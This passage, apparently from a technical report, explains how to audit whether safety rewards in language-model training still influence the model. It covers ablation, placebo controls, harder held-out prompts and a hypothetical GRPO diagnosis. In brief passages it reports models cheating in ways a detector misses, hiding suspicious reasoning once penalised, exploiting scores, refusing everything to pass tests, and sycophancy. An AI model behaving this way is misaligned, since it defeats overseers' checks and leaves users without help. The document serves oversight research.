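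Splitting the data this way makes false alarms more likely. Six prompt types and three ranges of token positions give 18 readings. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 17% of checks will produce at least one. Small groups are also unreliable. Verma describes an evaluation on 36 samples whose ranking changed when it grew to 500.

Auditors can therefore wait for several low readings in a row before investigating, but a single low reading is a good reason to save a checkpoint. The point where a term loses its influence is the most useful one to study later, and recreating it after the run can take a lot of compute.

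### After training: replaying checkpoints and removing the term

To replay a checkpoint, an auditor loads it, keeps its parameters fixed and measures the safety term's gradient on many batches. If the term is a reward, the batches should contain responses generated by that checkpoint. Repeating this for a series of checkpoints shows when the term lost its influence.

Ablation is the strongest test because it measures the safety term's effect after clipping, normalization, the optimizer and the other objectives have acted. The auditor continues training from a checkpoint in two branches with the same data order and random seed, but removes the term from one. If the term was idle, the branches stay close together. If it was still improving the model's behavior, the improvement slows or stops in the branch without it. If it was stalled, the behavior in that branch gets worse.

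A branch is useful only if the checkpoint restores the run correctly. Wen and colleagues found five faults in resuming runs, none of which produced an error message. In one, the optimizer's step count was lost. The loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by as much as 3.7%, while uninterrupted runs differed from one another by at most 0.02%. An auditor should therefore first run a branch with no changes and confirm that it matches the original run.

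Ablation has several limits:

- **Cost.** Repeating the whole run doubles the expense. Branches from five checkpoints, with three seeds each, with and without the term, and each lasting 1% of the run, would add 30%.
- **Variation between seeds.** If the share of unsafe responses varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, three branches on each side can reliably detect only a difference of about 7 points. Using matching seeds helps at first, but in reinforcement learning the branches soon generate different responses.
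- **Delayed effects.** In Wang's experiments with game-playing agents, the 4-billion-parameter model that received the prediction reward was ahead of the ordinary run around step 25. By step 85 its success rate was zero. A comparison that stopped at step 25 would have favored the reward that ruined the agent.
- **Momentum.** The optimizer's running averages preserve part of a term's influence for dozens of steps after its removal, so a very short branch understates the effect.
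- **Redundancy.** If refusal examples and a safety reward both teach the model to refuse, removing either may change nothing because the other makes up for it. The auditor also has to remove both together.

A satisfied safety term can become necessary again later, so an ablation that finds no effect justifies removing the term only for as long as the ablated branch was trained.

### Placebo controls

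Ablation shows whether a term has an effect, but not whether the term's content causes it. To test that, an auditor can replace the term with a placebo that produces similar updates from meaningless content.

Wang did this with the prediction signal from the collapsed agents, this time using it as an additional loss instead of a reward. The extra loss trained a 4-billion-parameter model to describe what it would observe next. In the placebo runs, the target was a description from another situation, a random string in the same format, or a series of random words. The table shows success rates on 140 household games. A dash means there is no result from this test.

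| Additional training | Seed 0 | Seed 42 | Seed 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| Correct descriptions | 68.6% | 57.9% | 52.1% |
| Descriptions from other situations | 81.4% | 67.9% | – |
| Random strings in the same format | 87.1% | – | – |
| Random words | 67.9% | – | – |
| A second pass over the same data, with no extra loss | 48.6% | – | – |

With seed 0, the three placebos averaged 78.8%, ten points more than the correct descriptions. The extra loss clearly had an active gradient and seemed to help, but not because of its content. Wang concludes that the additional update acted as a regularizer, making training more stable or general regardless of the loss's content. Random noise in the gradient didn't have the same benefit.

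The result is less clear for a larger model with 8 billion parameters. Two of the three runs with correct descriptions collapsed, and the third reached 85.0%. One of the collapsed runs had been leading at 71.9% before it fell to zero. The run with descriptions from other situations reached 79.3%. Correct descriptions may therefore have made training riskier at that size, though Wang had only a handful of runs to compare.

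An auditor can make a simple placebo for a safety reward by shuffling the safety scores among the responses in each group. The scores keep their mean and spread but no longer indicate which responses are safe. For refusal examples, the auditor can replace each example with a harmless prompt and an ordinary answer of similar length. Shuffling the refusals would make a poor placebo because most of them would suit any harmful prompt. The auditor then compares how safely the three branches behave.

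| Result on safety tests | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The real term does better than both the placebo and no term | Its content matters |
| The real term and the placebo do equally well, and better than no term | The extra update helped, regardless of content |
| All three do equally well | The term is idle or redundant, or the test is too short or noisy |
| The real term does worse than the placebo | It may have the wrong sign, or the model may be exploiting the score |

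### Harder held-out prompts

To tell a satisfied term from a dormant one, an auditor needs prompts that are harder than those in training, not just worded differently. If the training data contains role-play, for example, the held-out set should include requests spread over several messages, harmful instructions inside documents, and responses that already have a harmful opening. It should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, since a model can pass the other tests by refusing everything.

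An audit shouldn't rely only on the classifier used in training. When Ward and colleagues penalized the cheating their detector could identify, the models ended up cheating at a high rate in ways it couldn't identify.

If the model fails on hard prompts, the auditor can run half of them through the safety term to find out why. If the term now has a clear gradient in the right direction, it works but lacked suitable training prompts. If the gradient is still zero, adding more such prompts won't help, and the auditor has to look for another cause, such as groups in which every response is unsafe. The auditor should keep the other half out of training to test whether the eventual remedy works.

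### A hypothetical run from alarm to diagnosis

Suppose a developer trains a model with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt. The rewards are a helpfulness score from 0 to 10 and a safety score of 0 or 1. The average safety score rises from 0.79 at step 100 to 0.89 at step 600, and every curve looks normal. Then an alarm goes off because the safety reward's gradient has been below 1% of the combined gradient for five checks in a row.

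The developer first rules out a coding error. The hand-written violations still produce a safety gradient in the right direction, so the term can still affect the model. The developer then looks at the readings by prompt type.

| Type of harmful prompt | Share of safety prompts | Mean safety score | All-safe groups | Mixed groups | All-unsafe groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 70% | 0.995 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
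| Role-play | 20% | 0.98 | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Spread over several messages | 10% | 0.01 | 0% | 4% | 96% |

Only 1.7% of groups are mixed, which explains the tiny gradient. The term looks satisfied on the first two types of prompt and dormant on the third. But a classifier that fails on long conversations could also give nearly every response a zero. To check, the developer replaces several final responses with refusals, and their scores rise to 1. Human reviewers also agree with the classifier on 58 of 60 responses, so the developer concludes that the model is behaving unsafely.

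Harder held-out prompts then change part of the diagnosis. The model responds unsafely to only 1 of 300 new direct requests but to 41 of 300 new role-play prompts (about 14%), so the term is satisfied on direct requests but not on role-play. When the developer runs half of the new role-play prompts through the safety reward, many groups contain both safe and unsafe responses, and the gradient returns. The training set therefore needs harder prompts of this type.

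Replaying earlier checkpoints reveals what happened with requests spread over several messages.

| Step | Mean safety score | Mixed groups | Correlation between safety score and advantage in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 71% | −0.35 |
| 300 | 0.08 | 30% | −0.40 |
| 600 | 0.01 | 4% | Too few groups |

At step 100 the model still gave some safe responses. But helpfulness scores varied much more than safety scores, and the unsafe responses were more helpful, so GRPO gave the safe ones lower advantages. Training then made safe responses so rare that there were few differences in safety left to reward, and the safety reward had almost no effect. The average safety score rose throughout because direct requests were much more common.

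The developer tests remedies in branches from step 600. Multiplying the safety weight by ten changes little, because 96% of the groups are uniform. Adding refusal examples for these conversations raises the mean safety score to 0.45 and the share of mixed groups to 62%. Under the old balance of rewards, training could eliminate the safe responses again, so the developer also rewards helpfulness only in safe responses.

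An alarm on the third type of prompt alone could have caught the problem at step 100, when changing the rewards might have been enough to fix it.

Verma's guide to failing runs lists what to check first for different dashboard readings. For example, if reward rises while evaluation scores fall, Verma recommends looking at the separate reward components and auditing behavior. The table below does the same for safety terms.

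| Pattern of readings | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The term's gradient is exactly zero from the first step | Missing data, a mask that hides the response, or a detached term | Count the visible safety tokens and differentiate the term alone |
| Safe and harmful hand-written responses get the same score | A broken classifier or a default score | Compare the classifier's and the trainer's records |
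| Nearly all groups are uniform, with high scores | A satisfied term, easy prompts, or a grader that misses harm | Use harder held-out prompts and a different grader |
| Nearly all groups are uniform, with low scores | The model no longer produces safe responses | Add refusal examples in a branch |
| Safety scores differ within groups, but the term's share is tiny or negative | Another reward has a larger spread, or the rewards conflict | Recompute the advantages with each reward normalized separately |
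| The gradient is large in each batch but averages to zero | A penalty that only adds noise | Train a drifted checkpoint on the penalty alone |
| The averaged gradient is large but behavior is flat, and removing the term makes it worse | A stalled term | Raise the weight in a branch and look for examples with opposing labels |
| The averaged gradient is large, but removing the term doesn't affect behavior | A redundant term, or a penalty that the model can satisfy without changing its output | Remove overlapping terms together, and rescale the penalized quantity by hand |
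| The gradient is confined to the first few tokens | Shallow safety training | Measure refusals after harmful openings of different lengths |
| The current cost is over its limit, but the multiplier is near zero | A slow multiplier | Branch with a fixed penalty or a faster multiplier |

More than one row may apply. In the hypothetical run, for example, a conflict between rewards led to uniform groups. The best place to look for the original cause is usually the earliest checkpoint with an abnormal reading.

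### What an outside auditor would need

An outside auditor can test the finished model's behavior through an ordinary interface, but can audit the training signal only if the developer kept records during the run.

| Record | What it allows an auditor to check |
|---|---|
| Data manifest and counts of the examples used | Whether the planned safety data reached the model |
| Reward code, weights and classifier versions, including changes during the run | Whether each term could act, and how strongly |
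| Raw safety scores for every response, before filtering and normalization | Whether low influence came from safe, unsafe or mixed groups |
| A random sample of the exact inputs to the reward function | Whether the reward saw what it was supposed to see |
| Per-term logs by prompt type and token position | When and where a term lost influence |
| Checkpoints with the optimizer state, multipliers and position in the data | Whether replays and branches confirm the diagnosis |

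Checkpoints take the most space. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the weights and optimizer state take about 112 GB in a common setup, so 20 checkpoints need about 2.2 TB. The auditor also needs computing time for the branches. If the developer can't share the model, the auditor could choose the tests and have them run on the developer's machines.

Logs alone are weaker evidence because the same faulty code may have produced both the training signal and the log. An auditor can test whether monitoring catches such faults by planting some without telling the team that monitors the run. Both sides should also agree on the alarm thresholds in advance. Wang took a similar precaution with experimental predictions, publishing a digital fingerprint of each one before the runs finished so that later changes could be detected.

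Published documents give outsiders only part of this information. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes its contents mainly as tests of the model's behavior, though it also disclosed the missing dataset. Anthropic's disclosures about exposed reasoning are further evidence that a company can report training errors publicly. Redwood Research credits Anthropic for these disclosures but argues that the repeated errors show inadequate processes. It estimates that noticing the error in the earlier models should have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable check for new training environments would take a couple of weeks.

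The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires most developers of general-purpose models to document the training process, including what they designed the model to optimize for, and to give this documentation to regulators on request. The Act's list of required contents doesn't specifically mention gradients for each term, ablations or checkpoints, so a developer could describe a safety term in detail without showing that it had any effect.

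### Testing behavior or auditing the training signal

Behavioral tests should carry more weight in deciding whether to release a model, because they measure the behavior the safety term was meant to produce. They can detect a problem even when no monitor covers its cause, which is how Anthropic's testers discovered the effects of the missing dataset. An active safety term doesn't guarantee that the model is safe, and a term may be idle because the model learned the intended behavior earlier in training.

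Auditing the signal can also find faults that have little effect on behavior, as was the case for nearly all of Gou and Lu's faults. A developer who investigated every abnormal reading could spend a lot of time on harmless errors.

But behavioral tests cover only the situations someone thought to try. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o. Tests of the finished model also come late and rarely identify the cause. Wen and colleagues found 61 problems in training setups for five models, 32 of them silent. Checks that compared one part of training with a trusted reference were the first to detect 29 of the silent problems. Tests of whole runs were the first to detect only one, though they measured training stability, not the model's behavior.

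A signal audit can also show whether a behavioral test is still trustworthy. If the reward code has accidentally penalized suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out, and a test for such reasoning will then find less of it even if the model is no safer. The developer can detect the penalty by checking the exact inputs to the reward function, but not from the test score.
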